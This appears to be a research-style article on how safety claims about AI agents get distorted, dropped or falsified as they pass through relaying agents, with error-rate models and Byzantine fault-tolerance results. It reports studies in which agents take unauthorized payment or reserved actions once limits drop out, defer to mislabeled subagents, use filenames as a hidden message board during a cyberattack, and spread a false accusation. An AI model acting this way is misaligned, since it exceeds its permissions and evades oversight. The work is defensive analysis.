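# How false safety status spreads through networks of relaying AI agents

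## What a safety claim is and how it passes between agents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. It keeps a memory, calls tools such as a browser or a payment service, and responds to the results. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, includes communication with other agents in the definition, alongside tool use. Agents now hand one another work, data and money, so each needs a way to tell which others are safe to deal with. Often it has no direct knowledge of another agent, only a message that the other agent passed a test, runs a safety filter, or lacks permission to spend money.

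A safety claim is a statement that a named agent has some property relevant to whether it can be trusted. Many safety claims reach an agent second-hand or third-hand, from agents that did not check them. As agents relay a claim, it can become false or, if it was already false, gain support.

### Why one agent needs to know about another

*PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own proof, mentions everyday cases such as a planning agent delegating to a coding agent and a customer-service agent asking a payments agent for a refund. Delegation carries the most risk because an agent that picks a helper usually gives it permissions as well.

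In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator (an agent that splits up a job and assigns the parts) works with four subagents, one of which has a risky goal. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cleaner whose script deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator let a subagent falsely labeled as belonging to its own model family run the cleaner, and another subagent checked only after the deletion. Across the systems tested, orchestrators acted on the risky subagent's response in 72.0% of the cases where another subagent had contradicted it. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often they obtained that response. No agent in these tasks relayed a safety claim, but the brand name had much of the effect that a safety claim would have had.

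An agent could test an unfamiliar agent by sending it a task with a known answer. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, objects that good tests are expensive and that passing one today doesn't guarantee passing tomorrow, since a provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. Having one party test carefully and many use the result costs less. That party is the issuer of the claim, and its result then has to reach the other agents.

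### The parts of a claim

Mittal outlines what an honest advertisement would contain for an agent that summarises legal clauses. It would give a reliability of about 0.91, the name, size and date of the benchmark behind that figure, the input length beyond which accuracy falls, the software version, and an expiry after thirty days. An independent party could add a signed statement of what it had tested. Mittal is writing about competence and reports no new measurements, but the list adapts easily to safety. A complete safety claim has a subject (the agent it is about), a property, the version tested, the test conditions, an issuer and a date.

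Suppose an agent R handles purchases for a firm. An issuer tests R and reports that "version 1 cannot make payments without approval". This sentence is careful by ordinary standards. It includes the subject, the property and the version, but not the date or conditions of the test. If somebody repeats it without attribution, the issuer is missing too.

The property is also ambiguous. "Cannot" might mean that the payment tool rejects any request without a valid approval, or that R never tried to pay without one during the test. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* by giving models a protected action, such as a payment, behind a tool that checked for proof of authorization. When the proof was invalid, two of the models still requested the action in more than half of trials (52.1% for Nemotron 3 Super and 54.2% for Llama 4 Maverick),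 but the tool blocked every request. An issuer who looked only at completed payments would therefore clear both models, even though their requests would have ruled them out. This matters to anyone about to connect R to a new account, because the new connection may lack the old tool's check.

Relays can also replace a narrow claim, such as "runs a safety filter", with the much stronger claim "is safe", which is shorter and easier to repeat. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves that an agent's response passed through a particular safety filter. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety. A filtered response can still be unsafe, since one filter they used caught 54% of the unsafe examples.

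Most issuers test an agent alone. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, citing an espionage campaign in which hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and give each piece to a different subagent. Testing R alone would not rule out such a failure.

Current protocols provide almost no way to record any of this. Mittal compared three common ways of advertising what an agent or tool can do: the Model Context Protocol, the "agent cards" of the Agent2Agent protocol, and function calling. All three describe how to make a call, but none has a field for reliability, the evidence behind the advertisement, or its age. So a claim about R mostly has to move as ordinary prose in messages, summaries and memory notes.

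### From the issuer to the agent that acts

Suppose the issuer reports its result to agent A, A tells B, and B tells C, which is about to give R access to the firm's account. A and B are relays because they pass on a claim they did not check. Meanwhile, R's developer releases version 2, which can make payments on its own.

The issuer's sentence is still true, since it was about version 1. But if a relay leaves out the version, or C does not compare it with the version it is dealing with, C acts on a false clearance, a claim that an unsafe agent is safe. The opposite mistake, a claim that a safe agent is unsafe, is a false alarm. In R's case, the firm loses a useful agent after a false alarm and can lose the balance of the account after a false clearance. A rival could also spread false alarms on purpose.

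The claim can mislead C in five ways:

1. A relay rewords it, so that "version 1 cannot make payments without approval" arrives as "R is safe for payments".
2. A relay lies, and reports a clearance that the issuer never gave.
3. Agents copy one another's verdict, until twenty of them vouch for R on the strength of a single test.
4. One party runs several identities and uses them as fake witnesses to confirm the claim.
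5. The claim goes on circulating after an update has made it false or the issuer has withdrawn it.

Several of these can happen together, and C may see the same thing in every case, a confident message that R is fine.

Some designers want agents to exchange such judgements routinely. In a gossip protocol, each agent passes information to a few others, which then pass it on. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) suggests attaching trust scores or blocklists to these messages so that agents learn from one another which agents are reliable. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that compromised agents can inject false descriptions of what an agent can do, that the protocol spreads these as fast as true ones, and that no central authority exists to revoke them.

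### The network as a graph

A network of agents can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each agent and a link from one agent to another wherever the first can send the second a message. A path is a series of links that leads from one agent to another, such as issuer–A–B–C, and its length is the number of links. A hub is an agent with far more links than most, so a claim that reaches a hub is one step from a large part of the network. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) measures the average path length and density of a real network of agents. The average path length indicates how quickly information can travel, and the density is the share of all possible links that exist.

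Experimenters tend to use a few simple network shapes. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) uses a chain, a tree in which agents send summaries up to a parent, and a complete graph in which every agent can message every other. In a chain, one bad relay can corrupt everything downstream. In a complete graph, C could ask the issuer directly if it knows who the issuer is.

Errors compound as a claim passes through more agents. Mittal calculates that, for delegated tasks, three agents in a row that are each right 85% of the time give a correct final answer only about 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). The same calculation applies to relayed claims if the agents err independently and none corrects another's mistake, but both conditions are doubtful for agents that run on similar models.

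A graph also shows when two confirmations come from the same source. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email and chat accounts in a live laboratory. One researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly dismissed the email as a trick, but they checked it by asking the chat account that the email called compromised, then congratulated each other on the redundancy. Counting agents gives two confirmations, but on the graph both lead back to that one chat account.

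Zhu, Chen and colleagues distinguish three structures: who can message whom, whose approval authorizes an action, and who can trigger it. They keep these separate because the links between agents do not show whose word should count. For example, B may have a link to C without having the authority to clear R.

### Honest errors and Byzantine faults

B makes an honest error if it shortens the claim and drops the words "version 1". If it tells C that R is safe and tells another agent that R is dangerous, it commits a Byzantine fault, the distributed computing term for arbitrary misbehaviour by a participant, including lying.

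Mittal points out that the Byzantine category formally includes any incorrect output, even a fluent, well-meant one. In practice, honest errors differ in that nobody aims them at a target and they tend to cluster, since agents with the same training data and prompts go wrong on the same inputs. A theorem that tolerates some number of faulty agents holds whatever made them faulty, so Mittal slightly overstates the problem in concluding that the classical defences fit such errors badly because they assume independent failures. Clustering does, however, make it less certain that the number of faulty agents will stay within the tolerated limit. If A, B and every other relay run on one model that tends to drop version numbers, they may all fail on the same claim at once.

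### Where agents exchange claims

Companies run platforms where their employees' or customers' agents interact. Microsoft red-teamed one with over 100 agents, each acting for a person across forums, direct messages and shared tasks. The operator of such a platform at least knows whose agents are present.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents only, opened in early 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments there from about 185,000 active agents. A small share of accounts were far more active than the rest, which suggests that the network has hubs. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, reports that roughly 1.5 million registered accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each, and that readers had few ways to tell an agent from a human or an impersonator. Twenty accounts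 that vouch for an agent could therefore easily belong to one person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a count by Zhang and colleagues that put 28.7% of Moltbook's content under safety-related themes, but the figure does not separate claims about particular agents from general talk about safety.

In other workflows, an orchestrator runs its own subagents, as in the tasks of Mao and colleagues. These networks are small and usually have one owner, which removes some reasons to lie, but they may make deference more likely. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as subagents helped make them defer to other agents. The same essay describes OpenAI agents that used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board during a cyberattack. A graph drawn from a system's design documents may therefore lack some of the links that its agents use.

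### What kinds of evidence exist

Theorems from distributed computing give exact conditions, such as how many lying relays a network can withstand. These theorems apply to participants that follow a fixed procedure, which language-model agents do only roughly.

Simulations let researchers vary conditions across a whole population. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning form opinions of one another by simple fixed rules and share them with neighbours, while the experimenters set how far gossip spreads, from no agents to all of them. These opinions resemble safety claims because they are about other agents, but opinions in such a model include no version number or test condition that could be lost when they are relayed.

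Experiments with language models have that realism, but in most of them the agents relayed something other than safety claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) planted fabricated claims through messages and simulated web articles, and honest agents could accept, remember and republish them. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) split the evidence for a fact among several agents and made one of them deceptive. Honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence after that agent had left. Both experiments are informative about how false claims persist, but they did not include an issuer who had tested anything or a subject that could change after the test.

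A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to late 2026 found no experiment in which an issuer tests an agent and the verdict passes along a chain of relays to an agent that must act on it. Chu's survey suggests that this gap is part of a wider one. Slow-acting threats to groups of agents, their supply chains and their governance accounted for 6.3% of its 144 classifications of published work.

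Four studies come close to testing this. Hu, in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), relayed the claim that an action was authorized, with or without a note that nobody had verified it. Without the note, one small model's approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60%. The claim was about an action, not an agent, but it lost a qualification much as R's claim might lose "version 1", so the result probably carries over well. Zhu, Chen and colleagues also passed approval claims through relays, and found that the effect of rewording depended on the model.

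*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match in subject matter. Its agents played games in which helping a stranger meant giving something up now and benefited the helper only through reputation. After each encounter, a witness broadcast a judgement of the other player. The experimenters then added two colluders that never helped, praised each other and made false accusations against honest agents. With most of the eight language models tested, the honest agents still ended up better off than the colluders. The honest agents could compare the gossip with their own dealings, and everyone read the same public message. C, however, has no past dealings with R, and what it hears has already passed through A and B.

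Shapira and colleagues saw agents pass on judgements outside any game, though the judgements were about people. Without prompting from the researchers, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the second agent became more careful. In a later trial, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and gave it a false accusation against a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook.

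## How a claim changes when honest agents restate it

Suppose A and B, the relays between the issuer and C, are both honest. They try to pass on what they heard accurately but sometimes make mistakes. The damage depends on how often they err and on the kind of error. Over many steps, a relay that turns "safe" into "unsafe" affects a claim quite differently from one that drops the words "version 1".

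### Relays that flip the verdict

The simplest model reduces the claim to one of two verdicts, "R is safe" or "R is unsafe". Each relay passes on the verdict it heard with probability 1 − e and the opposite verdict with probability e, independently of the other relays. Write pₖ for the probability that the report is right after k relays. The next report is right if the last one was right and the relay copied it, or if the last one was wrong and the relay flipped it back by accident:

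pₖ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₖ + e(1 − pₖ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives pₖ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(pₖ − ½), so each relay multiplies the report's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2e. If the issuer's own verdict is right, then p₀ = 1 and

pₖ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵏ) / 2

If each relay has a 5% chance of flipping the report (e = 0.05), the report is right about 80% of the time after five relays, 67% after ten and 56% after twenty. Mittal's figure of 61% for three agents in a row treats every error as permanent. The flip model gives 67% for the same agents because a second error can cancel the first. Under this model, accuracy falls toward 50% but never below it. At 50%, the report carries no information, though it may still sound confident.

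Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same model for messages between AI agents. They call 1 − 2e the fidelity of a message and let it rise with the message's length. But longer messages cost more and take up more of the receiver's context window, which limits how much text a model can read at once. They checked their theory on synthetic simulations, so a realistic value of e has to come from other work.

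### Qualifiers that drop out

Once a relay drops a qualifier, later relays can't restore it, because an agent that receives "R cannot make payments without approval" can't tell that the claim once included a version number. If each relay keeps "version 1 only" with probability 0.9, the qualifier survives five relays 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and ten relays 35% of the time. The probability falls towards zero instead of one half because later errors don't cancel earlier ones.

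A claim with several qualifiers is more likely to lose at least one. Suppose a claim includes the version, the test conditions, the date and the issuer, and each has a 0.9 chance of surviving a relay, independently of the others. All four then survive five relays only 12% of the time.

The qualifiers on a clearance are mostly limits on what the test covered. Without them, the clearance extends to cases nobody tested, such as R's version 2, and even to cases the issuer deliberately excluded.

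Alarms can become too broad in the same way, as when an agent restates "version 1 failed the test" as "R is unsafe" after the developer has fixed the fault. But an agent choosing a helper mostly wants to know which agents it can use, so the claims it collects are likely to be clearances. In that setting, dropping qualifiers probably produces more false clearances than false alarms.

A claim can lose its uncertainty as well as its scope when an agent restates it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty at handoffs, describes an agent that still has several plausible hypotheses but must fill a field that accepts one answer. The next agent then treats that answer as settled. An agent filling in a "safe: yes/no" field, for example, can't record that something is only probably safe.

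### Many copies of one claim

Suppose the issuer tells b agents, each of which tells b others, and so on for k steps. This produces bᵏ final reports, and someone who collects them all may be able to recover the original verdict even when each report alone gives almost no information about it. Probability theorists call this the reconstruction problem on trees.

A rough count shows when it works. On average, right reports outnumber wrong ones by bᵏ(1 − 2e)ᵏ. If the reports erred independently, chance variation in that difference would be about √(bᵏ). The first quantity outgrows the second as k increases if

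b(1 − 2e)² > 1

If each agent passes a claim to b others and each restatement reverses it with probability e, reports on the same branch share its early mistakes. An observer who sees only the final reports can still guess the original claim better than a coin toss at any depth if b(1 − 2e)² is above 1, but doesn't approach certainty. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) includes a proof that this advantage persists above the threshold. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* cites an earlier proof that, with b = 2 and equally likely errors in both directions, the advantage otherwise vanishes as depth grows, and extends the threshold to slightly lopsided errors. To stay above the threshold, e must be below about 0.146 with b = 2, or about 0.211 with b = 3.

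When one kind of error is much more common than the other, an observer can sometimes recover the verdict even below the threshold, but according to *Information flow on trees*, counting the reports on each side is not enough.

The theorem applies to an observer who sees all the final reports, such as a platform operator with access to every agent's messages, whereas C receives only one. With b = 2 and e = 0.1, the network is above the threshold, but a single report that has passed through ten relays is right only about 55% of the time.

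Agents could also combine reports. Liu and colleagues analyse a tree that runs in the opposite direction, with many agents at the bottom and each parent taking a majority vote of its children. Weak evidence either grows from layer to layer or fades to chance, with a sharp boundary between the two. For three children with independent errors, a vote multiplies a small advantage by about 3/2 and each message, with error probability e, multiplies it by 1 − 2e, so the evidence grows only if e is below 1/6. Shared errors reduce the gain from voting, which is a problem for agents that run on the same model.

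### Breadth, depth and lost messages

C might hear about R through several chains that start from different tests. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) studies this case for word of mouth among people, with examples such as whether to vaccinate a child. The model requires only a yes-or-no claim, so it fits safety verdicts about as well.

Each message reaches the next relay with probability p and otherwise disappears. If it arrives, it may have mutated, and the two directions of mutation can have different rates. M is 1 minus the sum of those rates, which equals 1 − 2e when they are the same. For chains of length T from independent sources, the number needed grows like

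1 / (pᵀM²ᵀ)

With far more chains than this number, a listener almost certainly learns the truth, and with far fewer it learns almost nothing. For ten relays and M = 0.9, the formula gives about 8 chains if no messages disappear and about 77 if each relay passes on 80% of them. The theorem is about very long chains, so these numbers indicate only the scale. The sources must also be independent, because twenty chains that start from one test of R can't correct a mistake in that test.

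This result assumes that the listener knows how the relays err. Jackson and colleagues prove that a listener even slightly unsure of the ratio between the two mutation rates learns nothing in the limit of long chains, however many chains it hears from. Suppose relays turn "unsafe" into "safe" 10% of the time and "safe" into "unsafe" 3% of the time. After many relays, about 77% of the surviving reports say "safe" whether R is safe or not. The true verdict still shifts that share by a tiny amount, but a listener that can't rule out a normal share of 75% or 79% can't tell whether the verdict or the error rates caused the shift. Listeners in agent networks probably don't know the ratio precisely, since no published experiment appears to have measured either rate for safety verdicts.

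Limiting the number of relays helps because it removes the most corrupted messages. With the 10% and 3% rates, a report about an unsafe agent is more likely right than wrong for up to seven relays. From the eighth relay on, most surviving reports give its status as safe. A platform could enforce a seven-relay cap, and so could a receiver that can see how many times a message has been relayed. Under that cap, hearing from more sources can only help the receiver judge the agent's status correctly.

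A platform that can't track distance can instead limit how many recipients each agent forwards a message to. When everyone forwards to many others, messages from far away outnumber those from nearby, and a limit reduces the imbalance. With the same mutation rates and p = 0.2, true messages outnumber false ones on average only if each agent forwards to fewer than about 4.6 others. WhatsApp adopted a limit of five. But as p approaches 1, as it would for AI relays with standing instructions to pass everything on, the limit falls below one recipient per agent.

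If agents forward some verdicts more readily than others, even the number of messages is informative. When agents forward most alarms but few clearances, hearing nothing about R is weak evidence that R is safe, provided the listener knows about this pattern.

### What language models leave out

These models give every relay the same error rate. Experiments with language models suggest that the rate depends heavily on the instruction, the language model and the part of the message.

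Experiments usually follow the telephone game, in which each model rewrites the previous model's text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked properties such as positivity and length, and found that biases too small to notice in one text can build up over a chain and pull texts towards a common form. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards, translate documents into another language and back again, for up to 100 rounds. One story began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. By the tenth round a bus had received the fine, and by the hundredth a small car had received compensation. A stricter prompt and less randomness in word choice both reduced the distortion.

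Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied something closer to ordinary relaying. They passed a short news article through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share "the important parts" with the next agent. On average, about nine of 26 details in the article survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The place name always survived. Percentages, quotes and durations had half-lives of one to three steps. Hedges had a half-life of one step, though the facts they qualified often survived.

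A safety claim's subject and verdict resemble the details that lasted, and its test conditions and the issuer's doubts resemble those that were lost. If relays with this instruction drop qualifiers as often as they dropped hedges, it is optimistic to assume they keep a qualifier 90% of the time. But the article contained only two hedges, so the exact half-life is unreliable.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure. Relaying made the tentative versions sound more certain and the sure ones less certain, until all ten converged on a moderately confident tone, about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If safety claims behave the same way, "we saw no failures in a short test" and "proven safe" will sound about equally certain by the time they reach C.

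In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told each agent to reissue the complete message and found nearly the opposite of Ghafouri and Ferrara's result. Each message was a work handover containing twelve facts, such as software versions, deadlines and prohibitions, which are a good stand-in for the parts of a safety claim. After six relays by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% survived, depending on the format. The instruction probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, although their texts and models also differed.

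When the small model used a fixed set of named fields, it lost a fifth of the facts in the first step, when it filled them in, but only 4.7 percentage points more over the next five, when it copied them. With free prose, it lost 21.8 points over those five steps. Zeng suggests having a strong model fill in the fields once and cheaper models copy them, but did not test this.

### Limits that disappear during delegation

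Qualifiers are more likely to be lost when an agent delegates a task, because it rewrites the task for another agent to use. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls it "constraint drift" when a safety constraint stops governing what agents do, even if it still appears in a prompt or summary.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it yet, even though it had a tool that could. None of the agents was malicious. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of equal peers in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors restate the task for the workers below them, did so in 11.7%. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the rate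 from 2.7% to 19.8%.

At every depth of hierarchy, more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, based on a language model's judgments of the transcripts. Deeper hierarchies did not consistently lose limits more often, which they would be expected to do if every relay had the same error rate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra levels mainly gave agents more opportunities to act after a limit was already lost. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

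GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, was among the worst at passing on limits. When it filled every role, the limit was lost in 44.7% of runs, but the workers still rarely took a reserved action. With Sol as supervisor and the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano as workers, the rate of unauthorized actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%, a problem that testing Sol alone would not have revealed.

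The agents here relayed a limit on their own authority, whereas a safety claim describes another agent. "Do not pay before approval" and "cannot pay without approval" are about equally easy to lose in a summary, so the early loss probably occurs with safety claims too. The rates of unauthorized action depend on which tools the agents had, and are weak evidence of how often C would act on a false clearance.

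### The route and the wording

Two studies by Zhu, Chen and colleagues help show whether a long route does harm by itself or only because agents reword the message along the way. In B1, they varied the route of an approval claim but kept the final message identical. None of the 27 comparisons between routes, across four models, reached the threshold they had set for a large effect, a difference of at least ten percentage points that chance was unlikely to explain. In B2, relays could rewrite the message.

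The table compares two of the routes, D and A, on the same 30 tasks under one approval policy. It gives the difference, in percentage points, in how often the last agent carried out an action whose approval was false. Negative numbers mean fewer such actions on route D. The tool checked signed approvals the same way on both routes.

| Model | B1: fixed message | B2: relays rewrite | B2 repeated |
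|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | −33.3 | −40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 |

Once relays could rewrite messages, the choice of route mattered a good deal for GPT-5.4 and Claude but little for the other two models. Ten of the 27 comparisons in B2 showed a large effect, but none did so in three or more models. The routes differed in more than length, so we can't estimate e from these results. They suggest that a designer who wants to know how a route affects safety claims should test it with the models that will do the relaying and read the messages that come out.

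A claim can also become less persuasive as agents relay it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents in small social networks with one or two persuaders who argued about public policy, and measured each agent's opinion after every round. With two opposing persuaders, direct messages from the one who opposed a policy shifted an agent's opinion by an estimated 0.22 to 0.32 over ten rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages from other agents relaying the same position added only 0.015 to 0.053. Per message, however, relayed arguments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro about as much as direct ones. With a single persuader, neither direct nor relayed messages had a consistent effect. These estimates are statistical associations and concern opinions, which an agent can't check, so they are weak evidence that C would discount a safety claim because it came second-hand.

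### Going back to the original

If repeated restatement causes the loss, agents can avoid much of it by returning to the source. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that had to work something out from evidence and pass on what they learned. All six models lost knowledge at handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record.

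Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared two defences. In one, a separate agent turned the user's original request into rules, and a monitor checked every tool call against them. This reduced unauthorized actions in every configuration of models and changed the share of completed tasks by at most 4.5 percentage points. In the other, each agent passed the rules on with the task and could narrow them but not widen them. This stopped all unauthorized actions, but the agents narrowed the rules so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. Similarly, if relaying agents could only make a safety claim more cautious, they might turn it into a false alarm.

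Once an error is in the message, agents can't correct it by copying more carefully; they need to check the original. In chains run by the small model, Zeng changed one person's name after the third relay. The wrong name survived the remaining three relays in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message contradicted it. Similarly, C couldn't learn from "version 2 cannot make payments without approval" that the issuer had tested version 1.

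## How many lying relays a network can withstand

A relay that lies can do more damage than one that makes random errors, because it chooses which claims to change and can tell different agents different things. Collecting many copies of a verdict can correct for random errors, but it helps much less against a relay that can produce copies at will. Researchers in distributed computing have worked out exactly how many lying participants a network can tolerate. Their guarantees hold whatever the liars do, as long as the number of faulty agents does not exceed the fault threshold, f.

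The limits below apply to unsigned claims, which a relay can alter without leaving a trace. Signatures relax these limits. The limits also depend on the agents' goal. One goal is for C to receive the verdict of an honest issuer that has tested R, even though the relays between them may lie. It takes more agents to ensure that all honest agents reach the same belief about R when the issuer may be lying too.

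### Getting an honest verdict to the receiver

Suppose C can't contact the issuer directly, and at most f of the relays between them lie. C can use the rule from Dolev's *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) and accept a verdict once f + 1 matching copies have arrived along disjoint paths, which share no relays. Each liar sits on at most one of these paths, so f liars can corrupt at most f copies. At least one copy must therefore have come through honest relays alone, and the others match it.

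This rule keeps C from accepting a false verdict on any network, but whether the true verdict gets through depends on the network's links. Since f liars can block or alter the copies on f paths, C needs f + 1 others, or 2f + 1 disjoint paths in total. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. If the connectivity is at least 2f + 1, every pair of agents without a direct link has that many disjoint paths.

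With only 2f paths, no acceptance rule can work in every case. If f paths deliver "safe" and the other f deliver "unsafe", the liars could be on either side. C would receive the same messages in both cases, so any decision it makes would be wrong in one of them.

C also has to know which paths the copies took, and a liar won't record its own involvement. In Dolev's solution, each relay adds the name of the neighbour that sent it the message, instead of its own name. A liar can invent the message's earlier history, but the next honest agent records the liar's name. Every altered copy therefore names at least one liar, so f liars can produce at most f false copies that have no names in common.

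Without such a record, C can only count copies, and Dolev points out that most of the copies C receives may be false.

Dolev assumes that honest relays pass on messages unchanged, but language models often don't. If A turns "version 1 cannot make payments without approval" into "R is safe for payments", its copy no longer matches B's, and A counts toward the f faulty relays the network can tolerate, even if the change wasn't deliberate. C could count differently worded claims as matching, but then the broad version would gain support from relays that passed on only the narrow one. Fixed fields for the subject, version and property would make a match easier to define.

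### Hubs, rings and better-linked networks

In a hub network, every message passes through one central agent. The network's connectivity is 1, so it can't withstand even one liar, because if the hub lies, C has no other path to compare. An orchestrator is such a hub if its subagents can't message one another. In a tree, an agent that lies can cut off or mislead every agent below it.

A ring does a little better because messages can travel both ways around it, giving C two disjoint paths from the issuer. If one agent on the left-hand path lies, C receives "unsafe" from the left and "safe" from the right. C then knows that an agent lied but not which one, so the ring also fails at f = 1.

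C could still protect the firm's account by refusing to use R unless both sides clear it. A single liar then can't produce a false clearance, but it can block any safe agent by raising an alarm or staying silent. With f liars, f + 1 disjoint paths are enough to stop false clearances, but 2f + 1 are needed to also let every true clearance through. A firm that can easily find another purchasing agent might settle for f + 1 paths.

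A network needs a connectivity of five to withstand two liars, so every agent needs at least five links. If an agent had only four, removing its four neighbours would cut it off. Adding agents doesn't help unless they add paths. In a network of a thousand agents, an agent with two links has no guaranteed protection against one liar, unless the issuer is one of its neighbours. Other pairs may have dozens of disjoint paths between them, so an operator that knows the graph could work out how many liars each pair of issuer and receiver can withstand.

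### When the issuer may lie

A lying issuer can tell C that R is safe and tell D that R is unsafe. If C controls the firm's account and D assigns the purchasing work, the two agents will treat R inconsistently. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe this problem in terms of generals who must agree on a common plan although some of them are traitors. A solution for safety claims must ensure that all honest agents settle on the same verdict and that, if the issuer is honest, this verdict is the one it sent.

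With three agents, one of which may lie, there is no way to guarantee both that the honest agents agree and that they accept an honest issuer's status. Suppose the issuer tells C "safe", and D tells C that the issuer said "unsafe". If the issuer is honest and D is lying, C has to accept "safe". But C would receive the same messages if the issuer had lied and D were reporting honestly, so it has to accept "safe" then too. By the same reasoning, D has to accept the status it receives directly from the issuer. If the issuer tells C "safe" and D "unsafe", the two honest agents therefore disagree. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms have often misled people, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.

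The three-agent result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f agents agree despite f liars, three agents could run it by each simulating f of them. One liar among the three would corrupt at most f simulated agents, so the method would let three agents agree despite one liar, which is impossible. Agreement despite f liars therefore needs at least 3f + 1 agents, including the issuer.

A network of four agents can withstand one liar. The issuer sends its verdict to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each accepts the majority of its three reports. If the issuer honestly sends "safe" and D lies, C still receives "safe" from both the issuer and B, so the majority is right. If the issuer is the liar, B, C and D are all honest, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

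To withstand more liars, the agents repeat the exchange, each passing on what the others reported hearing. For each number of liars f, the table gives the size of the smallest fully linked group that can withstand them and the number of messages the algorithm uses to settle one verdict.

| Liars (f) | Disjoint paths needed to deliver a verdict | Agents needed to agree | Messages per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
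| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 3,609 |

Settling for rough agreement doesn't lower the requirement. Lamport and colleagues prove this for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and the result would also apply to agents that only need similar risk scores for R.

In a network where some agents have no direct link to each other, agreement is possible if and only if the liars number fewer than a third of the agents and less than half the network's connectivity (Dolev, 1982, *The Byzantine generals strike again*). Tolerating two liars therefore requires at least seven agents, each with at least five links.

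Honest agents can agree on a false verdict. If the issuer never tested R but tells every agent it is safe, the honest agents all accept a false clearance even though the algorithm has worked correctly. Lamport and colleagues discuss the same problem with a faulty radar and recommend using several separate radars. For safety claims, this would mean having several issuers each test R.

These proofs also assume that an agent knows who sent each message and can tell when one is missing. Agents in a company's own system may meet both conditions. On an open forum like Moltbook, the sender's name is much less reliable.

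### Waiting for several sources

Recording routes and repeating exchanges is a lot of work for a large network whose agents mostly gossip. *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment*, by Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, studies a simpler rule for keeping copies of a database up to date. Fewer than t participants are faulty, and an honest participant accepts an update and starts passing it on only after receiving it from t different others or directly from the source. In the notation used so far, t is at least f + 1.

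The rule doesn't depend on what the message is about, so it applies to safety claims if agents can recognise matching claims and tell their senders apart. Agents don't need to know the route a claim took, because every honest sender has applied the rule before passing the claim on. If C hears from A that R is safe, and A is honest, then A heard it from t agents or from the issuer.

If t = 3 and two liars invent a clearance for R, they can send it to every agent as often as they like, but each honest agent counts only two sources. The first honest agent to accept the claim would need to hear it from three liars, and there are only two. So no honest agent accepts the claim or passes it on. *Diffusion without false rumors* (2003), the journal version of the paper, takes its title from this guarantee.

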